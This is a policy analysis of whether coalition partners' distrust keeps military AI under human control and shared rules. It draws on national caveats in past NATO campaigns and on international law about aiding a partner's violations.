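# Coalition interoperability as a pressure to keep constraints on military AI

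## The argument that allies keep military AI constrained

Interoperability is the ability of different nations' forces to operate together, and it depends on equipment, procedures, people and law. States that fight alongside allies rely on them for intelligence, targets, bases and airspace. Some analysts argue that this reliance restrains military artificial intelligence (AI), because allies may refuse to support a system they do not trust. A state that wants their help therefore has a reason to keep its AI under shared rules and human control. Other analysts describe the opposite pressure, in which cautious states give up their limits to keep working with faster-moving ones.

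### One strike, three countries

Suppose one country's surveillance drone detects a mobile missile launcher. A second country's software compares the launcher with several hundred other possible targets, ranks it near the top and proposes a weapon. An officer approves, and an aircraft takes off from an airbase in a third country and destroys the launcher. Soldiers call the steps from detecting a target to striking it and judging the result a kill chain, and three governments each provide part of this one.

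A coalition is any group of states running an operation together, whether or not they belong to a standing alliance such as NATO. Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, expected AI to cause more trouble in ad hoc coalitions, which lack the treaties and institutions that help allies coordinate.

The strike is hypothetical, but its parts exist. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), the Maven Smart System helped generate and prioritise targets in the war between the United States and Iran earlier in 2026. Maven is targeting software from the American company Palantir, and it was running Anthropic's language model Claude. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) recounts that a US Army team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. *Technology and Trust* (Posey and Stenzel, 2024)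 describes American plans for a network that would connect NATO members' sensors and use AI or automation to match a weapon to each target.

Posey and Stenzel quote the US military definition, in which interoperable forces can "provide services to and accept services from other systems, units, or forces". The drone footage, the ranking and the runway are all such services, and their owners can withhold them. There is also legal interoperability, which means managing the differences between partners' legal obligations so that they can still operate together lawfully.

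Each of the three countries brings its own rules of engagement, the orders that set when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. Each may also have its own constraints on AI, which are limits on what a military AI system may do. A constraint might confine the system to certain targets or a certain area, require a person to approve each strike, or make sure an operator can stop it.

Most of the dispute concerns human control, which here means people's authority over a system's use of force. NATO expert bodies have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects in favour of "appropriate levels of human judgment". *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) notes that American guidance describes this standard as deliberately flexible.

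Human control also comes in degrees. The most common definition of an autonomous weapon, from a US Defense Department directive, is a system that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, but most researchers treat autonomy as a spectrum, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI can turn hours or days of work into seconds. Both statements may be true of the officer in the example, but an ally could still wonder how much someone with a few seconds for each target really decides.

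### Who has made the argument

In 2018 General Denis Mercier, then one of NATO's two top commanders, told the alliance's leaders that legal, ethical and political differences over new technology could "endanger our capacity to operate together". Lin-Greenberg cited a survey in which 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. The two countries hosted more than 60,000 American troops. He suggested that in a future war either government might oppose an ally's use of AI-enabled lethal weapons on its territory.

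The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, published another early version of the argument, this one based on engineering, before NATO adopted its own AI principles in October 2021. Developers have to decide how to label data, which data to use and what counts as an acceptable outcome, and those choices depend on what their government has decided about human control and accountability. If governments settle these questions separately, their systems will differ in their technical foundations, so the allies cannot leave the ethical questions until late in procurement. The CEPA article warned that one ally might field a system "seen as unacceptable by another" and that, at worst, a joint operation could become impossible.

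Stanley-Lockman (2021) reasoned similarly in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. She wrote that if allies disagreed about their responsibilities and the risks of military AI, gaps could emerge in their political willingness to share risk and in "authorization to operate alongside one another". Authorization is important here because a government can refuse it. She dealt with AI in intelligence, command and mission support, which is closer to the ranking software in the example than to the autonomous weapons she left aside.

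Both are early statements about what could happen. At the time, Stanley-Lockman found that the allies mostly agreed and that the United States was the only country to have adopted ethical principles for AI in defence. She advised Washington to help its allies form their own views.

Five years later the United States looks more like the outlier. Kliman (2026) writes in *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* that Washington has moved away from a blueprint for responsible military AI that 60 countries endorsed in 2024. The United States, Israel and Ukraine now use AI across their operations, including for targeting, while European allies have generally shown more restraint. Kliman argues that without a baseline standard for specific uses, the United States and its European allies will struggle to field interoperable capabilities.

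Summers comes closest to saying that restraint benefits a force. He calls good oversight a source of strategic advantage and uses British targeting doctrine to explain why legality isn't enough. The legal adviser judges whether a force could lawfully strike a target, while the policy adviser judges whether it should. A lawful strike can still open a rift in a coalition.

The general warning that differences between allies may well be costly doesn't settle which allies should change. A coalition whose members have all dropped human approval is as interoperable as one whose members all insist on it. Concluding that allies keep military AI constrained takes several more steps, which those who give the warning mostly leave unstated.

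### Five premises

Written out in full, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Allies attach their own limits to joint operations and keep them under pressure.
2. An ally that distrusts how a partner will use its help has reason to withhold that help, and does withhold it.
3. Allies share a standard for military AI that a constrained system meets and an unconstrained one fails.
4. An ally can tell which kind of system its partner is using.
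5. The help a state would lose is worth more to it than the military gain from removing the constraint.

The limits in premise 1 have long been known as national caveats, restrictions that a state places on how its own forces may be used in a joint operation. Coalition staffs have tracked them in "enormous spreadsheets", according to Probasco, Mayo and Kahn in CSET's *Coalition Operations* (September 2026). The argument about AI assumes that governments will insist on limits for a partner's software as firmly as they have for their own troops.

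For premise 2, Lin-Greenberg identifies a reason allies might refuse to share information: they worry that a partner will use it for some other purpose. Turkey, for example, may have used intelligence it received for the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in northern Syria. AI increases this concern because building and running these systems can require allies to share raw data in bulk, rather than the finished briefings they used to share. But allies with this concern may still share their data, because governments tolerate a good deal of distrust to stay on good terms with a powerful ally.

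Oktenli objects that NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use for AI in defence, which seem to support Premise 3, don't set thresholds. They require a member's systems to be accountable and governable but don't specify how much human approval is enough. The American AI Action Plan is no more exact. It calls for "secure and reliable" systems without defining those terms, as the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* points out.

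Premise 4 is about what an ally can see. The country that supplied the drone footage will learn that a strike took place, but it won't automatically learn whether the officer studied the software's recommendation for ten minutes or clicked through it. *Shared Responsibility*, a 2022 article in The National Interest, raised the related problem that different nations' systems will pass their outputs to operators and analysts across a coalition, so people in one force will act on the outputs of another force's algorithms.

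How the premises depend on one another is easier to see with a little algebra. Let *p* be the chance that an ally withholds its help from a state whose AI is unconstrained, and *q* the chance that it withholds help from the same state with the constraint in place. Let *V* be the value of the help and *G* the military gain from removing the constraint, measured on the same scale. Then the alliance gives the state a reason to keep the constraint only if

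(*p* − *q*) × *V* > *G*

Even an enormous *V*, as with an airbase that has no substitute, gives a state no reason to keep the constraint if *p* and *q* are equal. They are equal when the ally cannot tell the two kinds of system apart, has no standard to sort them by, or would refuse in any case because it thinks the war is illegal. If the ally would refuse a state with unconstrained AI 90% of the time and the same state with constrained AI 80% of the time, only 10% of the airbase's value counts in favour of the constraint.

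Kliman recommends that allies begin by agreeing on AI for logistics, cyber defence and intelligence processing, even if they never agree on lethal targeting. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants cooperation to survive, but it would shrink the left-hand side further, because much of the cooperation could continue whatever happened to the disputed constraint.

### The rival hypothesis

Under the rival hypothesis, states need each other just as much, but cooperation favours the rules of the member that moves fastest. More cautious members come under pressure to conform, and those that don't are left out.

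Oktenli describes how this could happen without anyone asking an ally to change its rules. He imagines three allies on one network. The first requires a person to authorise each engagement, the second permits autonomous engagement inside a pre-approved box, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation. They differ in what he calls their authority threshold, the point at which a state's rules require a human decision before a system may use force. If the network acts faster than any commander can deliberate, it may act on the most permissive of the three thresholds. The strictest ally would then learn only afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbid. Oktenli says this is not yet a crisis, and he doesn't think it is inevitable, because engineers could make a shared system default to the most restrictive threshold any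 participant has declared.

Burden-sharing is another source of pressure. In NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided weapons and little training in using them, so a handful of allies carried out most of the campaign. Lin-Greenberg expected AI to divide alliances in the same way, into "haves" and "have-nots", with the haves complaining that the others contribute too little. Stanley-Lockman saw that countries with a higher ethical threshold for what they develop and contribute could face a similar complaint, because their partners may feel that they are not sharing the risk to life equally. The paper that warns of lost authorization therefore also contains a reason for cautious countries to loosen their constraints.

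Some of the pressure to deploy military AI faster comes from Europeans themselves. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, urges European allies to accelerate the "coherent and safe" deployment of military AI so that they can manage without the United States.

At their 2026 summit in Ankara, NATO's members pledged to develop drones, a warfighting cloud and AI models, and to make them interoperable. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that whoever defines the standards will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. It gives the example of the cruise missile that Britain and France supplied to Ukraine. Ukraine could not at first fire it at targets inside Russia, because the mission-planning software and data fell under American export rules and needed Washington's approval. This example fits the rival hypothesis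 poorly, since the American rule was the stricter one. It supports the narrower claim that the state controlling the software sets the terms, whether strict or loose.

Those terms have recently been loose. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires "any lawful use" language in contracts for AI services (Defense One, 2026). It also contains the line "speed wins" and creates a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. By June, policy had tightened somewhat. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes an order setting up voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release, and a memorandum that bans using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance.

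Allies have continued to adopt American military AI. Britain announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy in September 2026, partly to increase interoperability. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, expect British reliance on American technology to continue despite anxiety in Westminster about a "kill switch". CSET reports that NATO's version of Maven received initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, whereas accreditation on American networks can take 18 months. The rival hypothesis would predict adoption at that speed, but the speed does not show that any ally dropped a limit to get the software.

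Allies can also stop relying on the United States. Several governments are publicly seeking "sovereign AI", and the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a trend among American allies towards greater autonomy in intelligence. Whether such a split supports the argument depends on whether the United States restores constraints to win the allies back or carries on without them.

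The two hypotheses do part company in other places:

| What to look at | If allies keep AI constrained | If cooperation favours the fastest |
|---|---|---|
| An ally objects to a partner's AI | The partner changes the system or its rules to keep the help | The ally drops its objection, or the partner goes ahead without it |
| National rules over several years | Permissive states move towards their stricter partners | Strict states loosen their rules after joining shared systems |
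| Settings on a shared system | The strictest participant's threshold applies | The most permissive threshold applies, or the strict ally loses its place in the chain |
| Buying a partner's software | Buyers demand proof of human control and get it | Buyers accept the supplier's terms |

An ally's refusal to help is the most visible kind of evidence and one of the hardest to interpret. If a government closes its airbases because it considers a war unlawful, that supports premise 2 but not the claim about AI. A refusal would support the whole argument only if it were based on how the partner's AI works or who controls it, and the partner responded by keeping or restoring a constraint.

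Both hypotheses could also be true within one coalition. In the invented strike, the country with the airbase can set conditions before the aircraft takes off, because its partners may be unable to replace the base at short notice. The country with the drone has much less leverage once its footage is in someone else's software.

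## National limits on force in past coalitions

Governments were limiting what their forces could do in coalitions long before military AI, so premise 1 has historical support. The wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya all produced disputes over national limits, and some of the limits stayed in place despite years of complaints from allies. But most of them applied only to the forces of the government that wrote them. An ally that objects to a partner's AI wants to change what the partner does, and there are fewer precedents for that.

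### How a caveat works

Members of a coalition usually agree on common rules of engagement, and Fermann, in *Regulation of the Use of Force in Military Organization and Coalition Forces*, measures national caveats against those rules. When NATO changed its rules in Afghanistan to allow more offensive operations, for example, Germany did not block the change but attached "special remarks" for its own contingent. German soldiers could use lethal force only against an attack that was under way or imminent. According to Saideman and Auerswald, in *Comparing Caveats* (2012), the wording seemed to rule out searching for Taliban leaders or bomb factories.

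Countries differ in who writes their caveats. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, voted every year on a mandate that could set the force's size, where it operated and even which particular aircraft it could use. The defence minister then added more detailed instructions, based partly on a guess about what parliament would tolerate. In France the president decided, while Canadian politicians left nearly all of these decisions to senior officers.

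Governments normally declare their written caveats to the coalition. Coalition staffs have kept spreadsheets of them since at least the Bosnia mission of the 1990s, according to *NATO at War*, a 2009 conference paper by Auerswald and Saideman. They found contingents that could not work at night, could not serve beside troops from a historical rival, or could not carry Afghans in their helicopters, even wounded ones. Unwritten caveats are harder to plan for, because a commander may discover one only when a contingent turns down a request. Some officers described "soft caveats", where a unit holds back on its own initiative to avoid a political row at home.

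A coalition commander who runs into a national caveat can look for another contingent, wait while the first consults its government, or drop the plan. Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, a Canadian who led the NATO effort in Kabul in early 2004, needed approval from Ottawa before exposing Canadian troops to higher risk. A reply could take 24 hours or more, and on a few occasions he had to find other troops while he waited. Rick Hillier, also a Canadian, commanded the whole NATO force at about the same time, but even he could not overrule the colonel in charge of Canada's contingent without calling Ottawa. Hillier nicknamed the Canadian battalion, officially abbreviated CANBAT, "CAN'T BAT" and often used more flexible allies instead.

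Commanders can also ignore national caveats. In *NATO at War*, the opening chapter of their book on Afghanistan, Auerswald and Saideman (2014) describe Colonel Roger Housen, who commanded the Belgian contingent in 2003 and 2004. His job included collecting heavy weapons in the dangerous Panjshir Valley, but Belgian rules confined his soldiers to Kabul. The defence minister refused him an exception, and he took them to the valley anyway. Brussels had no procedure for monitoring him and would have found out only if someone had died. Governments will probably find an ally's software even harder to monitor than their own commanders.

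### The red card in an air operations centre

A government writes a caveat in advance, but it also needs a way to refuse a particular mission. Each contingent therefore has an officer who holds its red card, a term borrowed from football. In an air war the refusals pass through the air operations centre, the headquarters that plans each day's flights. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, described the process to an audience of military lawyers in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*:

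1. The commander's staff put together an air tasking order, a daily document that assigns targets to aircraft. Short's covered a thousand or more aircraft.
2. Each nation consults its capital about the targets it has received.
3. The capital accepts a target or rejects it, often because its lawyers do not consider the target a valid military one.
4. If a rejection arrives in time, the commander gives the target to a country with a less restrictive view of the law.
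5. If the aircraft are already in the air, the commander cancels the strike.

Pilots can refuse a strike at the last moment. A late refusal can spare the target, at least for that day, whereas an early one may only mean that a pilot from another country carries out the strike.

Refusals inside the headquarters were less orderly. Alan Cole, a Royal Navy commander, wrote in *Legal Issues in Forming the Coalition* that an operation run from NATO's Kabul headquarters regularly involved officers from more than ten nations, and that it wasn't obvious whose caveats applied. Some officers, when asked to authorise a mission their own government considered unlawful, believed they had to stop it. Others handed their role to a colleague whose country allowed it. Military lawyers had to learn which course each officer would take.

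These staff officers' decisions had already produced both outcomes that Oktenli foresaw for a shared AI network. The strictest country's rule governed everyone when an officer blocked the mission, but if the officer stepped aside, the mission went ahead under a more permissive rule. Cole notes that stepping aside reduced the number of operations lost, which is presumably why a coalition in a hurry would prefer it.

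### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its president, Slobodan Milosevic, to withdraw his forces from Kosovo. NATO's air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Short, had expected political leaders to approve categories of target and let him choose the individual targets. Instead, leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved fixed targets one at a time. Short could attack tanks and other mobile targets whenever he liked, but he thought they were the wrong targets.

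Britain and France had a direct say over what American aircraft could attack. Britain had to approve the targets of every American aircraft based on its soil, including B-52 and B-1 bombers at Fairford and F-15E fighters at Lakenheath. (Short says that the British parliament gave this approval, but he probably meant the government.) France vetoed some targets for all NATO aircraft, including a crossing known as the "Rock-and-roll Bridge". Strictly speaking, this was more than a red card, because it applied well beyond France's own aircraft and bases. The veto came from NATO's practice of acting by consensus.

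That October, Short told a Senate committee that France had flown less than 8 percent of the strikes. Tully (1999), reporting on the hearing for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, wrote that the general blamed Washington for not pressing Paris harder. In his later talk to the lawyers, Short said Washington could have dictated terms before the first night, because the Europeans could not fight an air war without the United States. It did not do so because it expected the bombing to last only three nights. Washington lost that leverage as the war dragged on, in his view, because its main interest was then to keep NATO intact, and it could not easily proceed without the allies' consent.

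The Americans also depended on allies for runways. NATO's strike aircraft flew from 15 bases in seven countries, according to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study by Benjamin Lambeth of the RAND Corporation.

The clearest change in how American pilots fought came after a strike near the city of Nis, on about the fiftieth day of the campaign. Two F-16s destroyed a bridge on a Saturday afternoon, which was market day, when about twenty civilians were on or near it. NATO's top leadership then allowed aircraft to bomb bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning. Short objected that this let Serbian forces use the bridges safely for the rest of the day and made his aircrews predictable. In the last ten days of the campaign, he could attack only targets with a low risk of civilian harm.

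These orders did constrain the leading state, but it's hard to say how much the allies were responsible for them. American leaders belonged to the group that issued the orders and had their own reasons to worry about pictures of dead civilians. The United States also restricted its forces in other ways, such as sending Apache attack helicopters to Albania but never authorising them to fight, because President Clinton did not want a ground war.

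Short is also a biased witness, because he was explaining why his own campaign had taken so long. He admits that NATO's political leaders would call it an extraordinary success. At the hearing Tully reported, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, agreed that stronger American pressure on the allies and more decisive force would have shortened the war. Senator Carl Levin replied that Congress had not supported ground troops either, and he called the results the best anyone could have hoped for from an alliance of 19 countries. The generals agreed with that assessment.

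Clark himself faced a red card on 12 June 1999, just after the bombing ended. Russian troops were moving to take over Pristina airport, and he ordered British soldiers to block the runways. Mike Jackson, the British general there, refused, telling him, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." The refusal worked because the lead troops were British. Clark appealed to the head of Britain's armed forces without success, and *NATO at War* recounts that he accepted that Jackson remained under British authority.

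### Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya

Allies mostly agreed about the legal basis for invading Afghanistan in October 2001, and more than 40 countries granted transit or landing rights. They agreed less about whom they could kill after the Taliban government fell. By 2003 the coalition faced tribal groups, foreign fighters and people who simply opposed foreign troops, and the United States considered more of them lawful targets than some Europeans did. According to Cole, planners handled this by checking that the country likely to carry out an attack regarded the person as a combatant.

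Allies also differed over how much harm to civilians was acceptable. In 2002, Canadian units under American command needed advance approval for any mission that risked collateral damage, so in practice the battle group had to call Canada whenever it left its base.

The coalition did settle on one demanding common standard for targeting. Many governments decided that the conflict had stopped being a war between states in mid-2002, which could have led to a separate set of targeting rules, but commanders kept applying the principles for international armed conflict. Cole gives a legal reason for this and a practical one, which is that staff have to rehearse a targeting process and a second set of standards would overcomplicate it. This is among the better precedents for the AI argument, since a shared system might also be easier to build and train people on if it had one strict setting. But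 the common standard did not change the American view of who counted as an enemy, and states outside the relevant treaty kept applying their own reading of customary law.

The allies' objections did not change American detention policy either. From June 2002, most partners moved to holding prisoners for a few days and then handing them to the Afghan authorities, while many refused to detain anyone. The United States kept classifying captives as "unlawful combatants" and holding them in its own facilities.

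Short wanted future coalitions to look like the one that fought Iraq in 1991, which countries joined on American terms or not at all. The coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 was also voluntary, but its members still set limits. Britain again had a say over the targets of American bombers flying from Fairford. Australia sent 14 F/A-18 fighters under its own rules of engagement and had its own officers review their targets. Early in the war, an Australian pilot called off an attack because he could not positively identify his target. Australia's limits applied only to its own aircraft and Britain's only to flights from British territory, so neither covered the much larger American force flying from aircraft carriers and bases in the Gulf.

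During the occupation that followed, some contingents operated under very strict limits. Japanese troops could not guard their own perimeter and relied on the Dutch, and a Thai battalion could not leave its camp. *NATO at War* reports that the number of partners with tight restrictions surprised the United States.

In the 2011 Libya campaign, countries differed mainly over whether they would bomb. Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force and stayed out of the air campaign. Dutch fighters patrolled the no-fly zone without striking targets on the ground, and Sweden, then outside NATO, flew reconnaissance. In June, US defence secretary Robert Gates complained that every NATO member had voted for the mission but fewer than a third had been willing to take part in the strikes. British pilots, who were among those bombing, aborted missions in March after seeing civilians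 in the area. The United States handed most of the strike missions to its allies in April. The campaign continued with whichever countries were willing, so a government could keep its limit without stopping the others.

### Meymana and the Riga summit

The most damaging story about caveats comes from Meymana, a town in north-western Afghanistan where Norway ran a small reconstruction team. In 2006 rioters attacked the team, which was outgunned and called for help. Nearby troops from NATO's International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), chiefly Germans, could not come because their governments forbade them to leave their assigned areas. British troops eventually arrived. An unnamed senior American general told the two scholars that "it was a near thing".

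Some details of this account are doubtful. *NATO at War* places the riot in the spring and blames a misunderstanding about an aid organisation, but news reports described what appears to be the same attack on 7 February, during protests over Danish cartoons of the prophet Muhammad. According to *NATO at War*, German officials also said that NATO commanders had never asked their troops to come to an ally's aid, and that the defence minister could have agreed to such a request. Allied officials disagreed.

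At NATO's Riga summit in November 2006, governments with caveats agreed that commanders could use their troops anywhere in Afghanistan *in extremis*, meaning in an extreme emergency. The promise might have helped the Norwegians at Meymana had it been in force then. Auerswald and Saideman point out that it did little for anyone planning an operation, because nobody had defined an emergency and a commander could not count on the troops in advance. Estimates of 50 to 80 known caveats in Afghanistan rest on statements by two NATO generals, one made the month before Riga and the other in June 2008. They give no sign that the summit made caveats rare.

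### Which governments impose caveats

Saideman and Auerswald studied ISAF from 2003 to 2009 to learn why members of one alliance restricted their troops so differently when fighting the same enemy. They conducted about 85 interviews with senior officials and officers, most of whom spoke anonymously. Over 30 were Canadian, 15 German and 10 French, and those three countries are the detailed case studies. They also graded the caveats of all 16 countries with 500 or more troops in Afghanistan, looking mainly at where the troops could go and whether they could take the offensive.

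They expected governments made up of several parties to impose tighter caveats. The least enthusiastic party can demand conditions before it agrees to send troops, and none of the parties can easily reopen the bargain afterward. A president or a single-party prime minister doesn't need to bargain this way, so the caveats depend on what that leader, or a trusted general, thinks about risk.

The table uses their grades but moves Turkey out of the coalition governments, because it had a single-party majority from 2002, before the period they studied began. Australia could go in either row, because its government changed type in 2007.

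| Government | Tight | Medium | Medium, then loose | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several parties in coalition | Belgium, Germany, Italy | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | | Denmark |
| President, single party or minority cabinet | Romania, Spain, Turkey | Australia | Canada, France | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

Six of the seven multi-party governments kept significant caveats, compared with four of the nine others. This is a tendency, but 16 cases are too few to show much more, and the grades involve judgment. Romania's grade had changed from "tight" to "medium" by the time of the 2014 book.

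The rival explanations accounted less well for national caveats. Public support for the mission averaged 21 percent in Poland and 35 percent in Britain, which both gave their troops wide freedom, but 38 percent in Germany, which restricted its troops heavily. Spain kept its tight caveats even after al-Qaeda-linked bombers killed 191 people in Madrid in 2004. The authors rejected national culture as a sufficient explanation because some countries changed too quickly for culture to be the cause.

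Canada loosened its limits after Rick Hillier became head of its armed forces in 2005. His predecessor, Ray Henault, had learned caution from a scandal in Somalia, where Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death. Hillier had served in the Balkans and loathed the restrictions there. Within about a year, Canadian commanders in Afghanistan were mostly informing Ottawa of operations instead of asking permission. France accepted more risk after Nicolas Sarkozy became president in 2007. He wanted France back in NATO's command structure and saw that influence in the alliance depended on doing more in Afghanistan, so he moved French troops from relatively quiet Kabul to a more dangerous area nearby.

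Of these cases, France best supports the rival hypothesis, because its government loosened its limits partly to gain standing among its allies. Canada loosened its limits because a general disliked them. Germany made an exception in 2009 more in response to the enemy than to its allies. As fighting spread into the north that spring, the defence minister lifted some restrictions on offensive operations, apparently without telling parliament's defence committee. The study suggests that practice probably tightened again after a disastrous airstrike that September. It also finds that, in general, Germany's caveats changed little even when the parties in government did.

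This supports premise 1 when a parliament has bargained over the limits, because such limits seem to last. A limit that depends on one president or general can disappear with the next appointment. An ally's policy on a partner's AI will be more durable if it also comes out of parliamentary bargaining.

### What caveats cost

In *Fighting against allies* (2014), a thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, Kingsley counted more than 200 different caveats in Afghanistan between 2002 and 2012. They constrained about a quarter of ISAF throughout the decade, even as the force grew. If that is right, years of summits and complaints hardly changed that share.

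Kingsley also argues that caveats badly damaged the campaign by dividing the coalition, delaying it and helping the insurgents. In the thesis, Kingsley judges operations by "unity of effort", the military principle that separate forces should work towards the same goal.

The evidence that caveats persisted is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. Governments classify their caveats, so Kingsley had to reconstruct the rules, partly from the American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011, and American diplomats were not neutral about European restrictions. The findings also depend on how harm is measured. A caveat almost always reduces unity of effort, because it stops one contingent from doing what others do, but it may not change who wins. Restricted troops should also often be compared with no troops at all. *NATO at War* argues that NATO has to let members opt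 out of particular missions, because otherwise many would vote against the whole operation. German soldiers who stayed in the north may still have been more useful to ISAF than no German soldiers.

Allied commanders seldom took such a generous view. They called heavily restricted contingents "ration-consumers", and the American, Canadian and British governments spent years trying to talk others out of their caveats. Restricted allies also had less influence. Saideman and Auerswald found that Canada seemed to have more say in Afghanistan than Germany did, despite sending fewer troops, because its soldiers would go where ISAF asked. A government that refuses to work with a partner's AI can keep that restriction, but it will probably lose influence in the same way, and its allies may stop consulting it.

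### Whether the leading state changed its conduct

Most caveats changed only what the troops of the country imposing them did. The commander gave the job to other troops, often Americans. *NATO at War* says that caveats, together with shortages of troops and equipment, forced the United States to nearly double its force in Afghanistan in 2009. That was a large change in American conduct, but away from restraint. When another ally can do the same job, the first ally's help is worth little more than avoiding the delay of replacing it, so *V* in the earlier inequality is small.

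Germany's restriction on sharing reconnaissance pictures in Afghanistan is much closer to the one that the AI argument needs, because Germany was trying to control what its partners did with its help. Its mandate barred it from the separate American-led counter-terrorism mission, so German officers could not distribute aerial pictures if someone might use them for that mission. According to Auerswald and Saideman, this could mean sharing the pictures with only part of ISAF, since the United States and Britain belonged to both missions. The counter-terrorism mission continued despite the restriction.

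Kosovo is the main exception. France blocked strikes on particular targets by any pilot, including Americans, and Britain could do the same for any aircraft flying from its bases. The United States could not get around either veto simply by finding a pilot from a more permissive country. It might have overridden France or flown more missions from elsewhere, but it valued the alliance more than the targets. Bases gave allies similar leverage again in 2025 and 2026.

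Even then, the allies were objecting to targets they could see on a list, such as a bridge or a power station, and didn't need to know how Short's staff had chosen them. A government that wanted to refuse strikes because of the software used to choose the targets would need information that the air tasking order, as Short describes it, was never meant to provide.

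## Legal reasons for an ally to withhold help

A government that lends a partner its runways or drone footage can break international law because of how the partner uses them. This gives the government a reason to refuse, as the first half of premise 2 requires. An ally has clearer legal grounds to refuse if it thinks a war is illegal, or has seen the partner repeatedly commit the same violation, than if it only distrusts the partner's software.

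### Helping another state break the law

The general rule is Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that Article 16 is customary law, which binds states without their signature. Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, a Chatham House paper written for governments, divides the rule into four conditions:

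1. The state gives actual aid or assistance. Bases and intelligence can both count, but political approval normally doesn't.
2. The help has a sufficient link to the wrongful act.
3. The assisting state has the required state of mind.
4. The act would also be wrongful if the assisting state had committed it.

A state that meets all four answers for its own help and not for the whole of its partner's act.

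The Commission's official commentary is inconsistent about the second condition. It first says help must have "contributed significantly" to the wrongful act, but later says a minor contribution may be enough. Moynihan prefers the first version, partly because the Commission repeated it in 2011 when it wrote similar rules for international organisations.

Lawyers disagree more about the third condition. Article 16 mentions only "knowledge of the circumstances", but the commentary adds that a state must give its help "with a view to facilitating" the wrongful act. If that means the ally must want the violation to happen, Article 16 would cover very few allies, since most share intelligence for ordinary military reasons. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025) takes a middle position, that the condition is met if a state knows its partner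 intends to act unlawfully, knows that the intelligence will help, and shares it anyway. On this view, no ally that passes on the position of a suspected drug boat could plead ignorance after some 20 American strikes on such boats. The Just Security article adds that human rights law might set a lower standard, under which consciously taking the risk would be enough, but accepts that this is unsettled.

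In the hypothetical strike on the missile launcher, the country that supplied the drone footage clearly contributed. But a missile launcher is an ordinary military target, so there may be no wrongful act to assist. If the software had instead mistaken a farm lorry for a launcher, the strike still might not be a violation, because the laws of war allow for honest mistakes by an attacker who took all feasible precautions. The country that supplied the footage would be responsible only if it knew that its partner was attacking without taking those precautions. One mistaken strike would hardly prove that it knew, although thirty might.

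The country with the airbase is in a different position, because if the war itself is illegal, every combat flight from its runway may contribute to the wrong, and its government can judge the war from public facts. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to attack a third state. This is a strong reason to close a base, but it applies regardless of how the partner's AI works, so *p* and *q* in the earlier inequality are equal.

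Governments also have few court rulings to guide them. Nolte and Aust found in 2009 that the rules on complicity were too undeveloped to settle many real cases, and that they had created political dilemmas for close allies of the United States. In 2016, Moynihan still described a lack of case law. For a defence ministry's lawyers, Article 16 is therefore mostly a risk to weigh before agreeing to help.

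### The duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions

Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, commits the parties "to respect and to ensure respect for" the Conventions in all circumstances. Every state accepts that this covers its own forces, but it is disputed whether a state must also ensure that other states comply.

In its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets common Article 1 as requiring states not to help with violations and to do what is reasonably possible to prevent them. On this reading, a state can breach the duty not to help without the intention that some lawyers read into Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The ICRC also says that a coalition member must opt out of a particular operation if it expects, from the facts or from past patterns, that the operation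 would violate the Conventions. If the ICRC is right, common Article 1 comes closer than Article 16 to the duty that premise 2 needs, because a pattern of unlawful strikes could oblige an ally to stop helping before it was certain that the next one would be unlawful.

The United States rejects the wider reading. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that the US did not accept a legal obligation to make its partners comply, though it often encouraged them to as a matter of policy. Some academic lawyers agree, arguing that the drafters in 1949 were thinking of each state's own forces and population. The International Court of Justice has favoured a broader duty but has not defined its extent. In April 2024 it declined to order Germany to halt arms exports to Israel, but reminded all states of their duty to avoid the risk that weapons they transfer will be used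 for violations.

A Dutch appeals court had gone further that February, ordering the Netherlands to stop sending parts for F-35 fighters to Israel because there was a clear risk that the aircraft would be used in serious violations. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the government had to reassess the export licence itself, and kept the halt in place in the meantime. The case was decided largely under export rules, which expressly require governments to assess risk. Few governments have comparable rules for sharing a target's coordinates.

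### What one ally's legal review tells another

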